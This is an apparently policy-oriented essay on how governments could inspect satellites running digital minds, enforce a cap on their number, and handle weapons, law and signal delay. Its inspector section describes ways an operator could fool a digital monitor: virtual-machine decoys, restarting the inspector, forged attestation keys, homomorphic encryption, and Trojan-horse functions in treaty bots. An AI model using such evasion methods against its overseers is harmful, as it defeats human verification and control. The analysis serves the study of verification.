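In the 1980s, Canada studied whether an international inspector satellite could check that countries were keeping weapons out of space. Spar Aerospace, a Canadian company, delivered its study of such a spacecraft, called PAXSAT A, in February 1985. Spar's president said that PAXSAT A would find out whether any satellite in orbit was a weapon disguised as something harmless.

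Dorn's *Peacekeeping Satellites* (1987) summarises the study's reasoning. Launches are so expensive that engineers must design each spacecraft closely around its task. An inspector can therefore learn a lot about that task from the satellite's orbit, its antennas, the openings in its body and the radio signals it exchanges with the ground. The study also considered instruments to detect gases and radiation. It concluded that disguising a satellite would be very difficult and very expensive.

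PAXSAT A could even have weighed a satellite without touching it. When the satellite fired its engine, heat sensors would measure how much fuel it burned, which gives the force F of the engine. The inspector would also measure the acceleration a, and the mass would then be:

m = F/a

For example, an engine with a force of 0.1 newtons would speed up a two-tonne satellite by about 4.3 metres a second in a day, but a four-tonne satellite by only 2.2. Dividing the satellite's mass by its volume, estimated from photographs, would give a density that hinted at what was inside. A government could use the same method to check whether AI1 is as light as SpaceX advertises.

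The PAXSAT A design shows that inspecting satellites would take a lot of fuel and time. The spacecraft would have carried 3,000 kilograms of fuel, about two-thirds of its total weight, and could have taken up to 90 days to reach a suspicious satellite.

Canada wanted other countries to be able to check the superpowers' claims. Dorn (1987) argued in *PAXSAT*, a magazine article, that American and Soviet findings on arms control were secret and often adjusted for political purposes. The two countries accused each other of breaking treaties, and nobody else could tell who was right. A cap on digital minds would raise the same problem if the only inspectors came from the countries with the most satellites.

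Critics asked why Canada should prepare to verify a treaty that did not exist. Dorn replied that detection methods had to keep pace with the weapons, and that evidence of a weapon in orbit would let other countries pressure its owner even without a treaty. Canada never built PAXSAT A. Secure World Foundation's *Verifying Compliance Constructs to Constrain Counterspace Capabilities* (2024) concludes that any space agreement will need both political progress and better technology before anyone can plausibly verify it.

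The form of a computer reveals much less about its function than the form of a weapon does. A satellite that fires projectiles needs different equipment from one that relays television, but engineers design general-purpose computers so that their function can change without any change in form. The same AI1 could forecast the weather in the morning and run 500 digital minds in the afternoon.

### What an inspector could find out

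An inspector who suspected that a satellite was breaking a cap would want to know whether it is a computer, how much it can compute and what it is running. Answering these questions requires different levels of access.

| Question | From outside | With the operator's cooperation | With access to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a computer? | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| How much can it compute? | Roughly | Yes, if the operator is honest | Yes |
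| What is it running? | No | Only what the operator discloses | Yes, unless encryption hides it |

A large computer in space is fairly easy to recognise from close up. It needs big solar panels and a big radiator, but not the large antennas that radar and communications satellites use to send much of their power away as radio waves. An orbital factory that melted metal might look similar, since it too would turn its power into heat, but it would need regular deliveries of material.

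An inspector could estimate the computing power from the size of the panels and radiator, but would have to guess which chips are on board unless the operator declared them.

A nearby thermal camera could also show roughly how hard the computers were working at that moment. By the earlier formula, the radiator on the June version of AI1 would be about 56 °C if the computers were using 120 kilowatts, and about 11 °C if they were using 60.

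Nobody has shown how to tell from outside what a satellite is running. Researchers have worked out some of what a chip was doing by measuring its power use or radio emissions, but usually with instruments attached to the chip or very close to it. A satellite's metal body would block most of these emissions, and hundreds of programs running at once would make the rest hard to interpret. To learn what is running, an inspector therefore needs the operator's records or access to the satellite's computers.

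Operators could give a government their logs, customer lists and copies of their programs. This would help the government catch careless operators, but an operator deliberately hiding running copies could leave them out of the logs.

### Inspection before launch

A satellite is much easier to inspect on the ground than in orbit. Officials could open it, count the chips, record their serial numbers and test the computer's speed to establish how much it could compute. They could then seal the satellite and watch it until launch. In 1988 the Soviet Union proposed a similar system, in which an international inspectorate would check payloads for weapons at launch sites.

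Inspecting every satellite would take a lot of work, because SpaceX would have to add 250,000 a year, or almost 700 a day, to meet the last of its licence deadlines. But they would come off a production line, so inspectors could open a random sample. If 1% of the satellites carried undeclared chips, opening 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Secrecy would be harder to deal with. To protect its technology, the United States controls access to American rockets and satellites at launch sites in New Zealand, Brazil and Britain, under agreements with those countries. A host country that wanted to open an American satellite to look for digital minds would need to renegotiate its agreement. Governments would be even less willing to open their military satellites.

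The main weakness of inspecting a satellite on the ground, as with licences, is that the operator can upload minds after launch. Inspectors can therefore work out the maximum number of copies the satellite could run, but not how many it will run.

Inspectors could use a visit before launch to install equipment that would keep working in orbit, such as a sealed device that monitors the chips. The operator could not easily remove it after launch.

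### A digital inspector

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to search a private computer without exposing its owner's legitimate secrets. A digital mind with full access to the machine would inspect it, report whether criminal activity was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. A human inspector who promised not to reveal a company's designs would still remember them.

Digital inspectors suit satellites particularly well because they could travel by radio or laser, without fuel. A government could send a copy to every satellite it wanted to check. The inspector could also stay on board and inspect the machine at random times. An operator can pause 500 copies of a digital mind in seconds, so an inspection with any notice would achieve little.

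Both sides would have to trust the inspector's code. Bostrom and Shulman suggest making it open source so that everyone could check it. That would be convincing if the inspector were a short program that counted running copies. But an inspector that was a digital mind might be more like today's AI systems, whose behaviour depends on billions of parameters that nobody can read like ordinary code. Bostrom and Shulman note that even if an AI were trustworthy, humans would find it hard to verify this.

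They discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce agreements between rivals. If two rivals built one together, the more skilled side might hide a "Trojan horse", a secret function that the other side could not detect. The less skilled side could instead design the system and the more skilled side could inspect it, but this would fail if the less skilled side could not build a good enough system.

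That arrangement might work for a cap. The government would write an inspector strict enough to catch violations, and the satellite company, which probably has better engineers, would check that the inspector did not steal secrets. But a government with a small budget might write one that the company's engineers could easily fool.

The company could also limit the damage from a hidden function by restricting what the inspector could send. If each daily report were only "violation" or "no violation", a dishonest inspector could leak at most one bit a day. At that rate, it could leak a typical 256-bit encryption key in less than nine months, but it would have to report a violation on about half of those days, which the company would notice.

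The inspector would also have to run on somebody's hardware. If it ran on the operator's chips, the operator could put it inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates a separate computer. The inspector would then examine an imitation with no sign of a violation while the extra copies ran elsewhere on the satellite. The operator could also pause the inspector, read its memory, or restart it until it gave the answer the operator wanted.

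One technical option is remote attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement of what software it is running, which someone far away can then check. An operator who extracted the key before launch could forge these statements, so the regulator would still need to inspect the chips on the ground. It would also need to know about every chip on board, since an undeclared chip would never have to sign anything.

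Alternatively, the government could put the inspector on a separate, sealed computer and install it before launch with a direct connection to the satellite's memory. The operator could not easily tamper with the computer, but would have to accept a foreign device with access to all of its customers' data.

Measurements from outside the satellite would make it harder to fool the digital inspector. If the inspector reported that half the chips were idle, but a nearby spacecraft found the radiator as hot as it would be at full power, the operator would have to explain the discrepancy. A government might therefore do better to combine a digital inspector on every satellite with surprise visits by a few inspector satellites than to use either method alone.

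Encryption could still defeat an inspector with full access to the machine. Bostrom and Shulman concede that wider use of cryptography may make some things easier to hide. A program normally has to decrypt data before using it, so an inspector could read the data at that moment. Fully homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a computer work on data that stays encrypted. An inspector would see the chips working, but only the customer, who holds the key, could read the results.

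This protection currently makes computing at least thousands of times slower. A satellite that could normally run 500 copies would run at most half of one. If a mind needed only 10¹³ calculations a second, the satellite could run about 50 hidden copies instead of 50,000. Faster methods would let a satellite hide more copies, and a government could respond by banning programs that its inspector could not read. Such a ban would also affect banks and hospitals that encrypt their data for good reasons.

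The inspector might be a running copy of a digital mind. The imaginary country's cap of 10,000 copies allows 20 satellites, so keeping one inspector on each would use up 20 of those 10,000 places. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without it, so a government would need the inspector's agreement to erase its memories after every inspection. A simpler program without a mind would avoid both problems. It could count copies of programs the regulator already knew, but it might not recognise a new kind of mind or notice that someone was mistreating a mind.

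## Disabling a satellite by force

If inspectors establish that a satellite is running more digital minds than the law allows and the operator refuses to stop, a government could try to stop the computer itself. The methods range from refusing to carry the satellite's data to detonating a nuclear weapon near it. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are developing weapons for use against satellites. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) notes that countries have so far used only the non-destructive kinds in active conflicts.

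Armed forces developed most of these weapons to cut a satellite's links with the ground, blind its cameras or destroy it. A computer running digital minds can keep running without links or cameras, so many of the weapons that don't destroy the satellite would do little to enforce a cap on their number.

### Cutting links, jamming and hacking

The mildest step a government can take is to leave the satellite alone but close its ground stations to the satellite's data and forbid its banks to handle payments to the operator. This works best when the network's owner cooperates. Samson and Brett report that the Ukrainian government worked with SpaceX to stop Russian troops in Ukraine from using Starlink.

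Without the owner's help, a government can jam a satellite's radio links by drowning them in noise. Forethought describes two attempts against Starlink. Russia jammed it in Ukraine in 2022, and SpaceX largely restored the service by changing its software. Iran's more sophisticated campaign in 2026 caused users to lose over 80% of their data. SpaceX reduced the loss to about 10% in some areas but never fully restored the service. Jamming of satellite navigation is also spreading, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026), but it affects receivers on the ground. Jamming would not stop a computer in orbit from running, and radio jammers do not affect the laser links that Starmind's satellites would use to communicate with one another.

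A hacker who gained control of a satellite could in principle order it to pause the minds running on it and save them, which would harm them less than any other way of stopping the computer by force. In 2022 hackers exploited a weakness in the ground network of the satellite company Viasat and disabled thousands of modems across Europe. Samson and Brett count 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the war between Russia and Ukraine up to March 2025.

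A government that hacked a satellite could also hit the wrong one and stop minds that were running legally. A pro-Russian group made a similar mistake in 2022, when it called for an attack on ICEYE, a Finnish company that supplies radar images to Ukraine, but published the address of a European Space Agency website. If the intrusion left the satellite unable to receive commands, nobody could go up and restart it.

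### Lasers and microwaves

China has ground-based lasers designed to blind or damage satellites' optical sensors, according to an American defence department assessment reported by SatNews (2025). France and Germany are also interested in lasers that disable satellites without destroying them. Blinding its cameras would impair a computing satellite much less than a spy satellite.

High-power microwaves are a more serious threat because they can damage electronics. According to Forethought, American intelligence believes China is developing such weapons. *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems* (Werner, 2026) reports on a Chinese research paper describing a ground-based microwave system for targeting satellites. The officer who presented the paper found it hard to imagine a commercial use for the system.

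Microwave weapons appeal to military planners because they leave the satellite in one piece and create no debris cloud. But burning out the chips would be as bad for the minds on board as a missile strike. The satellite would also be unable to steer, so it could endanger other satellites until it fell out of orbit.

### Grappling and towing

In January 2022 a Chinese satellite called Shijian-21 docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite in geostationary orbit and towed it to a higher orbit, out of the way of working satellites. In the second half of 2025 Shijian-21 docked and undocked with another satellite, Shijian-25. Samson and Brett think this was probably the first refuelling of one satellite by another at that altitude, though China has not confirmed it. A towing spacecraft could visit more targets if it could refuel.

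Companies want to use the same techniques to repair satellites and remove debris. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a spacecraft able to remove a dead satellite could also capture or disable a working one. The Space Review points out that a repair craft's guidance system could also steer it into a collision. A government that built a fleet of tow craft to enforce a cap would therefore alarm other countries with satellites, whatever it said about its intentions.

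Unlike the satellite that Shijian-21 towed, a working satellite can move away. France, Germany, India and Japan have also started or expressed interest in programmes for "bodyguard" satellites to protect others. Towing a computer to a higher orbit would not stop it running, since its panels would still be in sunlight. To end the computation, the tow craft would have to turn the panels away from the Sun or drag the satellite down into the atmosphere, where it would burn up with the minds on board.

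### Four satellites destroyed by missiles

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile carries a small interceptor into space but does not put it into orbit. The interceptor finds the target with its own sensors, adjusts its course and destroys the satellite by colliding with it at very high speed. Since 2007, four countries have each destroyed one of their own satellites this way.

| Year | Country | Satellite | Altitude | Pieces tracked | What became of them |
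|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | China | Fengyun-1C | 865 km | 3,536 | Nearly 2,500 still in orbit in April 2025 |
| 2008 | United States | USA-193 | About 250 km | 174 | All gone after about 1.7 years |
| 2019 | India | Microsat-R | About 300 km | More than 100 | Some still in orbit three years later |
| 2021 | Russia | Cosmos 1408 | 470 km | Over 1,800 | About 67 left in February 2024 |

Altitude explains most of the difference. Air slows objects in low orbit until they fall, and it is much thinner at 865 kilometres than at 250. The 2008 strike used a missile-defence interceptor, and at least 152 of the 174 pieces had fallen by the time CelesTrak, a website that publishes satellite orbits, wrote its *USA 193 Post-Shootdown Analysis*. Fengyun-1C's remains make up almost 19% of all the debris that the American military tracks, according to CSET.

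Governments and analysts have often misjudged how long debris would last. *India Conducts Successful ASAT Test* (Shaikh, 2019) reports that the head of India's defence research agency said the pieces of Microsat-R should be gone within 45 days. But the collision had thrown some of them into much higher orbits, where they lasted longer. U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021) overestimated how long the debris would last, as more than 96% of the tracked pieces fell within about two years.

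Even the forecast for Fengyun-1C's debris looks too pessimistic. CelesTrak's *Chinese ASAT Test* predicted that 79% of the pieces it analysed would still be in orbit after a century, but over a quarter of all those catalogued had fallen within 18 years. CSET explains that solar activity expands the upper atmosphere, which brings debris down faster. Some debris could still remain a hazard for decades. Secure World Foundation (2022) lists fragments from a Soviet test in 1968 that were still in orbit 54 years later.

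Debris endangers everyone who uses space, including the country that fires the missile. After the Russian test, the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, sheltered in their capsules. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* reports that China more recently made an emergency launch of an empty Shenzhou spacecraft because debris had damaged a window on the one its astronauts were supposed to use.

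SpaceX has assigned almost all of its million Starmind satellites to orbits above 600 kilometres, where destroying one would probably leave debris in orbit for many years. Each satellite's dense rack of chips might break into many dangerous fragments, and the satellite could weigh at least twice as much as Fengyun-1C, which was under a tonne.

### Nuclear weapons

In the 1960s the United States had a nuclear weapon designed to destroy satellites. Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) describes Program 437, a missile with a 1.4-megaton warhead that could reach satellites up to 1,300 kilometres high. The warhead would probably have destroyed anything within eight kilometres.

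The radiation would have spread much farther. In 1962 the United States set off a warhead of about the same size 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Charged particles from the explosion became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and damaged several satellites over the following months, including Ariel 1, Britain's first. A similar explosion today could disable thousands of satellites from many countries. A government that used one to remove an operator's extra copies would also destroy its allies' weather, navigation and communications satellites, along with any digital minds running legally in nearby orbits.

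### One missile for each satellite

Forethought concludes that orbital data centres are easier to destroy than data centres on the ground, but much harder to steal data from. A satellite is easy to see and has no walls. Nobody works on board, so a thief cannot bribe a technician or plug in a device.

Whether it makes sense to destroy satellites depends on the size of the fleet. Forethought estimates that an interceptor costs tens of millions of dollars and a replacement satellite a few million. The satellite figure may be too low, since Forethought values the chips in one satellite at about $9 million in its appendix, but the attacker would still probably spend more than the operator lost. At $20 million per missile, destroying the 1,760 Starmind satellites that fit below 600 kilometres would cost about $35 billion, and destroying a million satellites would cost $20 trillion.

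Destroying the satellites would also take an attacker too long. In the 1980s Soviet planners wanted a fighter-launched missile that could destroy at least 24 satellites in 36 hours, according to Secure World Foundation's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). That is 16 a day. SpaceX, starting in 2033, would have to launch about 137 satellites a day to meet its 2035 deadline. At the Soviet rate, destroying 1,760 satellites would take 110 days and destroying a million would take 171 years.

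Existing missiles are also limited in range. Russia's cannot reach beyond low orbit, and can be fired only when a satellite passes over the launcher, which can take several days. Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) describes a 2013 launch that rose to about 30,000 kilometres and was probably a test of a missile for higher targets, but finds too little evidence to say whether China will ever put one into service. Interceptors based in orbit could change these limits, and the United States has paid for prototypes as part of its Golden Dome missile-defence project.

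Forethought thinks that the defender of a large constellation has the advantage, because an attacker must disable satellites one at a time while the defender launches replacements in batches. This is convincing for SpaceX, which owns its rockets, but a small company that broke a cap would have to pay other companies to launch its replacements, and they could refuse. A missile might therefore be practical only against a single satellite. If the satellite held 500 copies, removing them would cost at least $40,000 per copy, while the operator pays about $2,300 a year to run each one in orbit. If it held 50,000, the cost of removal would fall to $400 per copy.

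### Whether the law would allow it

A state that disabled a satellite on its own register would have few legal problems beyond debris, since it already has jurisdiction over the satellite. Disabling another state's satellite would raise more legal problems.

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit or to station them in space in any other way. It does not mention warheads that missiles carry up from the ground, and the United States kept Program 437 after it joined the treaty in 1967. Forethought considers a nuclear explosion in orbit a clear breach of the treaty, which is true if the weapon was kept in orbit but less clear if it was launched from the ground. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 applies more directly because it bans nuclear explosions in space, though China never joined it. Article IV does not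 ban conventional weapons in orbit, but it does ban weapons tests and military bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

Article IX requires a government that plans to destroy a satellite to first consult every country whose satellites the debris might threaten. China gave no warning before destroying a satellite in 2007, while the United States announced its 2008 interception in advance. Neither faced legal consequences.

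On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) says this formalised a policy the country had followed since 2008. More than 30 other countries have since joined it. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine for a resolution calling on all states to make the same promise. Taipei Times (2022) reports that, of the four countries that had carried out such tests, only the United States voted in favour. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained.

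The resolution is not binding, and both it and the American promise cover only tests, so a government that shot down a satellite to enforce a cap could claim that it was not conducting a test. Negotiations on stricter rules have stalled because countries disagree about which weapons to regulate and how to verify compliance, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* explains.

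The main obstacle is the UN Charter, which applies in space through Article III of the Outer Space Treaty. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states from using force against one another. The exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and action the Security Council has authorised. Most lawyers would treat deliberately destroying another state's satellite as a use of force, and running too many digital minds is not an armed attack. The Security Council could decide that the extra minds threatened international peace, but the United States, Russia and China, which operate most satellites, could each veto the decision.

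The legal position would be different in war, when states may attack military targets. CSIS, a Washington think tank, asks in *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* whether armed forces will increasingly treat commercial satellites as legitimate targets. If an army used a satellite's minds to plan operations, the enemy could argue that the satellite was a military target, but that argument would have nothing to do with the cap.

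A state can respond to another state's illegal act with countermeasures, which means breaking one of its own obligations to that state until that state complies. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. Countermeasures cannot involve force, and they must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must first demand that the other comply, and must also offer to negotiate.

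Which measures are lawful therefore depends on whether the satellite's state of registry has accepted the cap. If it has not, it has done nothing illegal, and other countries cannot lawfully take countermeasures. They can still refuse to trade with the operator or carry its data, because they have no general duty to do either. If the state has joined a cap treaty but lets its companies exceed the cap, the other parties could arguably take the normally illegal step of jamming the satellite's links until the state complied, but they could not destroy the satellite.

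Registration also helps determine which country has been attacked. In 2003 the International Court of Justice found that an attack on an American-owned tanker flying another country's flag was not in itself an attack on the United States. By analogy, if somebody shot down the imaginary satellite registered by country B and owned by a company in country C, B would have a stronger claim than C to be the victim.

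States could avoid most of these problems by consenting in advance. Liberia, which registers many of the world's merchant ships, agreed in 2004 that the United States could board a Liberian ship suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction if Liberia did not answer a request within two hours. Parties to a cap treaty could let one another disable satellites on similar terms, but this would not help against a state that did not join.

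### The minds on board

Unlike a shipment of illegal drugs, a satellite that breaks a cap on digital minds may hold hundreds or thousands of beings that matter morally. They probably did not choose where to run and may not know that they are illegal. Governments that have limited births have sometimes treated parents brutally, but few people would defend killing the children born over the limit. If digital minds deserve similar consideration, using a missile to enforce a limit on their number is indefensible.

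Backups weaken this objection. If every mind has a backup on the ground, destroying the satellite erases only the memories each has formed since its last backup. Some philosophers would count this as a period of amnesia, and others as a death followed by the creation of somebody very similar. But an attacker would rarely know whether backups existed or how old they were, and an operator could refuse to make backups so as to use the minds as hostages.

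An attacker who could not see what the satellite was running would not know whether the minds on it were suffering, which someone might give as a reason to destroy it. That reason would also apply only to caps meant to prevent suffering. If a cap is meant to protect elections or a welfare budget, the extra copies could be happy.

A better argument for force is deterrence. If operators expected to lose their satellites, they might never launch them, so one strike could prevent many violations. But a strike would cost the operator only a satellite worth a few million dollars, and it could kill the minds on board. A court could deter the operator equally well by taking the same amount from its bank account, if it could reach the account.

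Destroying the satellite may also achieve very little. Forethought recommends that operators launch satellites empty and upload AI models once they are in orbit, so that no one can steal the models beforehand. An operator who did this would normally keep the originals on the ground. After an attack, the operator could upload them to another satellite or rent computers in a country without a cap, and the number of running copies would soon recover. The strike would permanently end only the minds that had no backup.

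If an operator launches a satellite empty, a government has one opportunity to disable it without killing anyone, before the minds arrive. At that point, though, the operator has not yet broken the cap.

### Switching off, seizure and blockade

Three other measures would end or limit the violation without destroying the satellite.

| Measure | What happens to the minds | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
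| Orderly shutdown | The satellite pauses and stores them | The operator, or whoever controls the satellite |
| Seizing control | They keep running, or move to legal computers | A state with authority over the operator or satellite |
| Blockade | They run until the hardware fails | States that control launches and ground links |
| Destruction | They lose everything since the last backup, or die | States with suitable weapons |

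An orderly shutdown gives a satellite time to save the contents of its chips' working memory, which a sudden power cut would erase. If each of the 72 graphics processors in a Starmind rack had 288 gigabytes of memory, as Nvidia's newest ones on the ground do, the satellite would have about 21 terabytes to save. Drives that could write 100 gigabytes a second would take three and a half minutes. Sending the data to another satellite over a 100-gigabit laser link would take less than half an hour, so the operator could also move the minds there.

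Copies of one mind could be transmitted to the ground even faster if the parts they share were already stored there. A missile takes roughly ten minutes to reach low orbit, which would feel much longer to a fast mind. An operator who saw the missile coming might save many of the minds, so an attacker that gave a few hours' warning could spare most of them with little disadvantage to itself.

Physically seizing a satellite is mostly impractical. The Space Shuttle brought two failed communications satellites back to Earth in 1984, but it retired in 2011, and no spacecraft now in service could retrieve a satellite 70 metres wide. Taking control of a satellite's systems is more realistic. A court with authority over the company could order it to hand over its passwords and appoint an administrator to run the satellite, as courts do with bankrupt firms. The administrator would have to move the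 extra minds to legal computers or store them, and would need money to keep the satellite working until then. A foreign government that took control by hacking would violate the jurisdiction of the state of registry.

A blockade would stop new satellites and parts from reaching the operator, and could cut off its communications. Any computer that depended on supplies from Earth would eventually stop working, but at the failure rate Forethought assumes, most of a satellite's chips would still work after five years. If communications were cut, the minds would spend those years isolated from Earth as their computer failed, which some people might consider crueller than a quick shutdown.

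The word "blockade" also covers both legal and illegal acts. A country may refuse to launch an operator's satellites or to serve them from its own ground stations. Stopping another country's rockets by force would violate the UN Charter, and a 1974 General Assembly resolution lists the blockade of a state's ports or coasts among its examples of aggression.

A government could reduce the need for these measures by requiring every satellite to have a renewal system before launch. The satellite would need a new signed code every month, and without one it would pause its minds and store them until a code arrived. An operator could ignore a command to shut down, but under this system the computation would stop if the operator did nothing. The check for the code would have to be built into the chips so that the operator could not remove it with a software update. The system would also need a long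 grace period, since otherwise a broken antenna or a hostile country's jammer could stop thousands of minds that were running legally.

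## Signal delay and the subjective time of fast minds

A shutdown order or a renewal code reaches a satellite overhead in low orbit within a few thousandths of a second. The same signal takes about four hours to reach Neptune and more than four years to reach the nearest star. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) warns that such delays would complicate governing distant settlements. If the settlers were digital minds running much faster than humans, each delay would seem far longer to them.

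### How long a delay feels

Light and radio signals travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, a speed physicists call c. A question and its answer therefore take at least 2d/c to cross a distance d and come back. A mind with a speed-up factor s experiences that wait as:

felt delay = s × 2d/c

Suppose a mind on the Moon runs at 1,000 times human speed and asks somebody on Earth a question. The signals take 2.6 seconds for the round trip, which the mind experiences as 2,600 seconds, or about 43 minutes. A person on Earth who asked the mind a question would notice only a short pause.

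| Round trip from Earth to | Human speed | 1,000 times human speed | 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit (550 km) | 0.004 seconds | 4 seconds | 1 hour |
| Geostationary orbit | 0.24 seconds | 4 minutes | 2.8 days |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Mars, at its nearest | 6 minutes | 4.2 days | 11.5 years |
| Mars, at its farthest | 45 minutes | 31 days | 85 years |
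| Jupiter, at its nearest | 66 minutes | 46 days | 125 years |
| Neptune, at its nearest | 8 hours | 11 months | 910 years |
| The nearest star | 8.5 years | 8,500 years | 8.5 million years |

The formula assumes that experience scales with speed. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a computer that runs the same computation in half the time produces the same amount of experience. They expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions, because computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. On the middle estimate that a mind at human speed needs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, one mind at 1,000 times human speed would use all the chips of two AI1 satellites, and one at a million times human speed would use those of 2,000.

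### How far apart minds can work together

In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulated people, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) argues that two minds can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. He calculates that minds running at 1,000 times human speed have to be within 15 kilometres of each other, which matches a subjective reaction time of a tenth of a second. By the same reasoning, the limit is 15,000 kilometres at human speed and 15 metres at a million times human speed.

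Fast minds therefore have a strong reason to live close together. Hanson expects them to crowd into a few dense cities, and he thinks slow physical transport would greatly discourage them from travelling in space. On this view, the operators most likely to move minds far from Earth are those running them slowly.

Minds that run at different speeds can still talk. In the blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson suggests that the slower mind could move to faster hardware for the conversation. He also expects minds that often talk to humans to run at close to human speed.

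### Why delay hardly matters in Earth orbit

For minds running at human speed, low orbit is well inside the 15,000-kilometre limit. A signal travelling halfway around the world through other satellites and back would take about 150 milliseconds. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a post on LessWrong, puts internet delays between distant countries at 200 to 300 milliseconds, and people hold conversations over those connections every day.

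For satellites in low orbit, waiting for contact can delay a signal much more than the speed of light does. Such a satellite is out of a given ground station's view for most of each orbit, so a government with one station and no relay satellites might wait 85 minutes to send an order to a satellite above another continent. That is longer than a signal takes to reach Jupiter and return when the planet is closest to Earth. More stations or a laser relay would solve this problem, but nothing can shorten the signal delay to Jupiter at a given distance.

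### Copying while an order is on its way

Suppose a government watches a distant computer constantly and orders it to shut down as soon as it sees the first illegal copy. The news takes d/c to reach Earth and the order takes d/c to get back, so the operator has at least 2d/c in which to make more copies. If the number of copies doubles every τ minutes, one copy becomes:

N = 2^(2d/cτ)

This holds only until the hardware is full.

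The copying time depends on the size of the mind and the speed of the connection. Copies on the same satellite could share most of their data, so a new one might start within a minute. The LessWrong post assumes that a mind takes up 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take 2.2 hours to send over a laser link of 100 gigabits a second. The table shows how many copies an operator could make from one mind before the order arrived, on a computer that can run 500.

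| Location | Doubling every minute | Every 10 minutes | Every 2.2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars, nearest | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars, farthest | 500 (full) | 16 | 1 |
| Jupiter, nearest | 500 (full) | 64 | 1 |
| Neptune, nearest | 500 (full) | 500 (full) | 8 |

The computer is full after nine doublings, so a longer delay would not let the operator run more minds. Even a million such computers would be full after 29 doublings. A government that knew how much hardware had left Earth could therefore work out the worst case in advance, unless the operator could build more computers in space.

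Governments also take much longer to notice and decide than signals take to travel. The FCC needed almost eight weeks to learn about Swarm's launch, roughly 160 times light's round-trip time to Neptune. To a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, that would have felt like almost 150 years. Within the Solar System, faster detection and decisions on Earth would reduce the time available for copying far more than moving the computer closer would.

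The delay gives the minds no warning, because no signal about the order can reach them before the order does. They would have to guess that one was coming.

Old information can also lead a government to overreact. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg (2018) compares slow controllers to someone steering a boat who reacts too late and swings from side to side. If a computer near Jupiter reports 600 copies against a limit of 500, Earth might order it to stop 100. But if the operator has already stopped 100 by the time the order arrives, obeying it would leave 400. An order to run no more than 500 would avoid the mistake, so a government should send distant computers limits rather than corrections.

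### Counting copies and counting subjective years

A cap on the number of copies doesn't limit how fast each one runs. An AI1 satellite that can run 500 copies at human speed could run a single mind at 500 times human speed, if programmers could divide the mind's work finely enough among the chips. Either way, the satellite would produce 500 subjective years of experience in one calendar year, but a law that allowed ten copies per satellite would forbid the 500 copies and permit the single fast mind.

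In the imaginary country with a cap of 10,000 copies, 10,000 minds running at human speed together live through 10,000 subjective years each calendar year. At 1,000 times that speed, they would live through 10 million and do perhaps a thousand times as much work without breaking the cap. They would need 20,000 satellites' worth of chips, twice as many as 10 million copies running at half human speed would need.

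Hanson expects the cost of a mind to rise in proportion to its speed up to perhaps a million times human speed, and much more steeply above that. Below that threshold, an operator who had reached a cap on copies could speed up the existing minds and get as many subjective years for the same money as by adding copies. The cap would then limit the number of individuals but do little to limit their labour.

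A cap on subjective years would close this loophole but would require more surveillance. An inspector would need to know how fast each mind had run throughout the year, because an operator could speed it up at night and slow it down before a visit. Hanson sees a similar difficulty with elections. He thinks one vote per emulation would work badly and that votes weighted by speed would be feasible only with intrusive monitoring.

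Philosophers also disagree about whether to count subjective years. Bostrom and Shulman's view implies that a mind that suffers for one calendar year at 500 times human speed suffers for 500 subjective years. Bostrom (2006), in *Desire, time and ethical weight*, had already argued that a desire's duration should be measured in subjective time. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, disagrees that longer subjective duration makes pain worse.

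He first separates how long people believe an experience lasted from how long it felt. Someone who had six minutes of pain but believes it lasted five is no better off, so only a difference in the feeling itself could matter. He then examines two theories of what felt duration consists of and finds it implausible under either that felt duration changes how bad a pain is. He does not claim to have shown that clock time matters instead, and he gives some credence to the idea that neither felt duration nor clock time matters.

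If clock time is what matters, a year of suffering counts as one year however fast the mind runs, so a cap meant to limit suffering should count copies. Mogensen's argument matters less for the other reasons for a cap, such as protecting wages. A worker who does 500 years of work in one year has the same effect on wages however long that year feels. A government unsure whether clock time or subjective time matters could limit both copies and total computation.

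Distance can also make copies hard to count. According to *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on hypothetical computers built around stars, signals would take about ten minutes to cross a swarm around a star like the Sun, so such a swarm might work as one intelligence or as a loose federation of smaller ones. To a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, ten minutes would feel like about a week. An operator could claim that the whole swarm was one mind, and an inspector would have trouble proving otherwise.

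### What delay costs the operator

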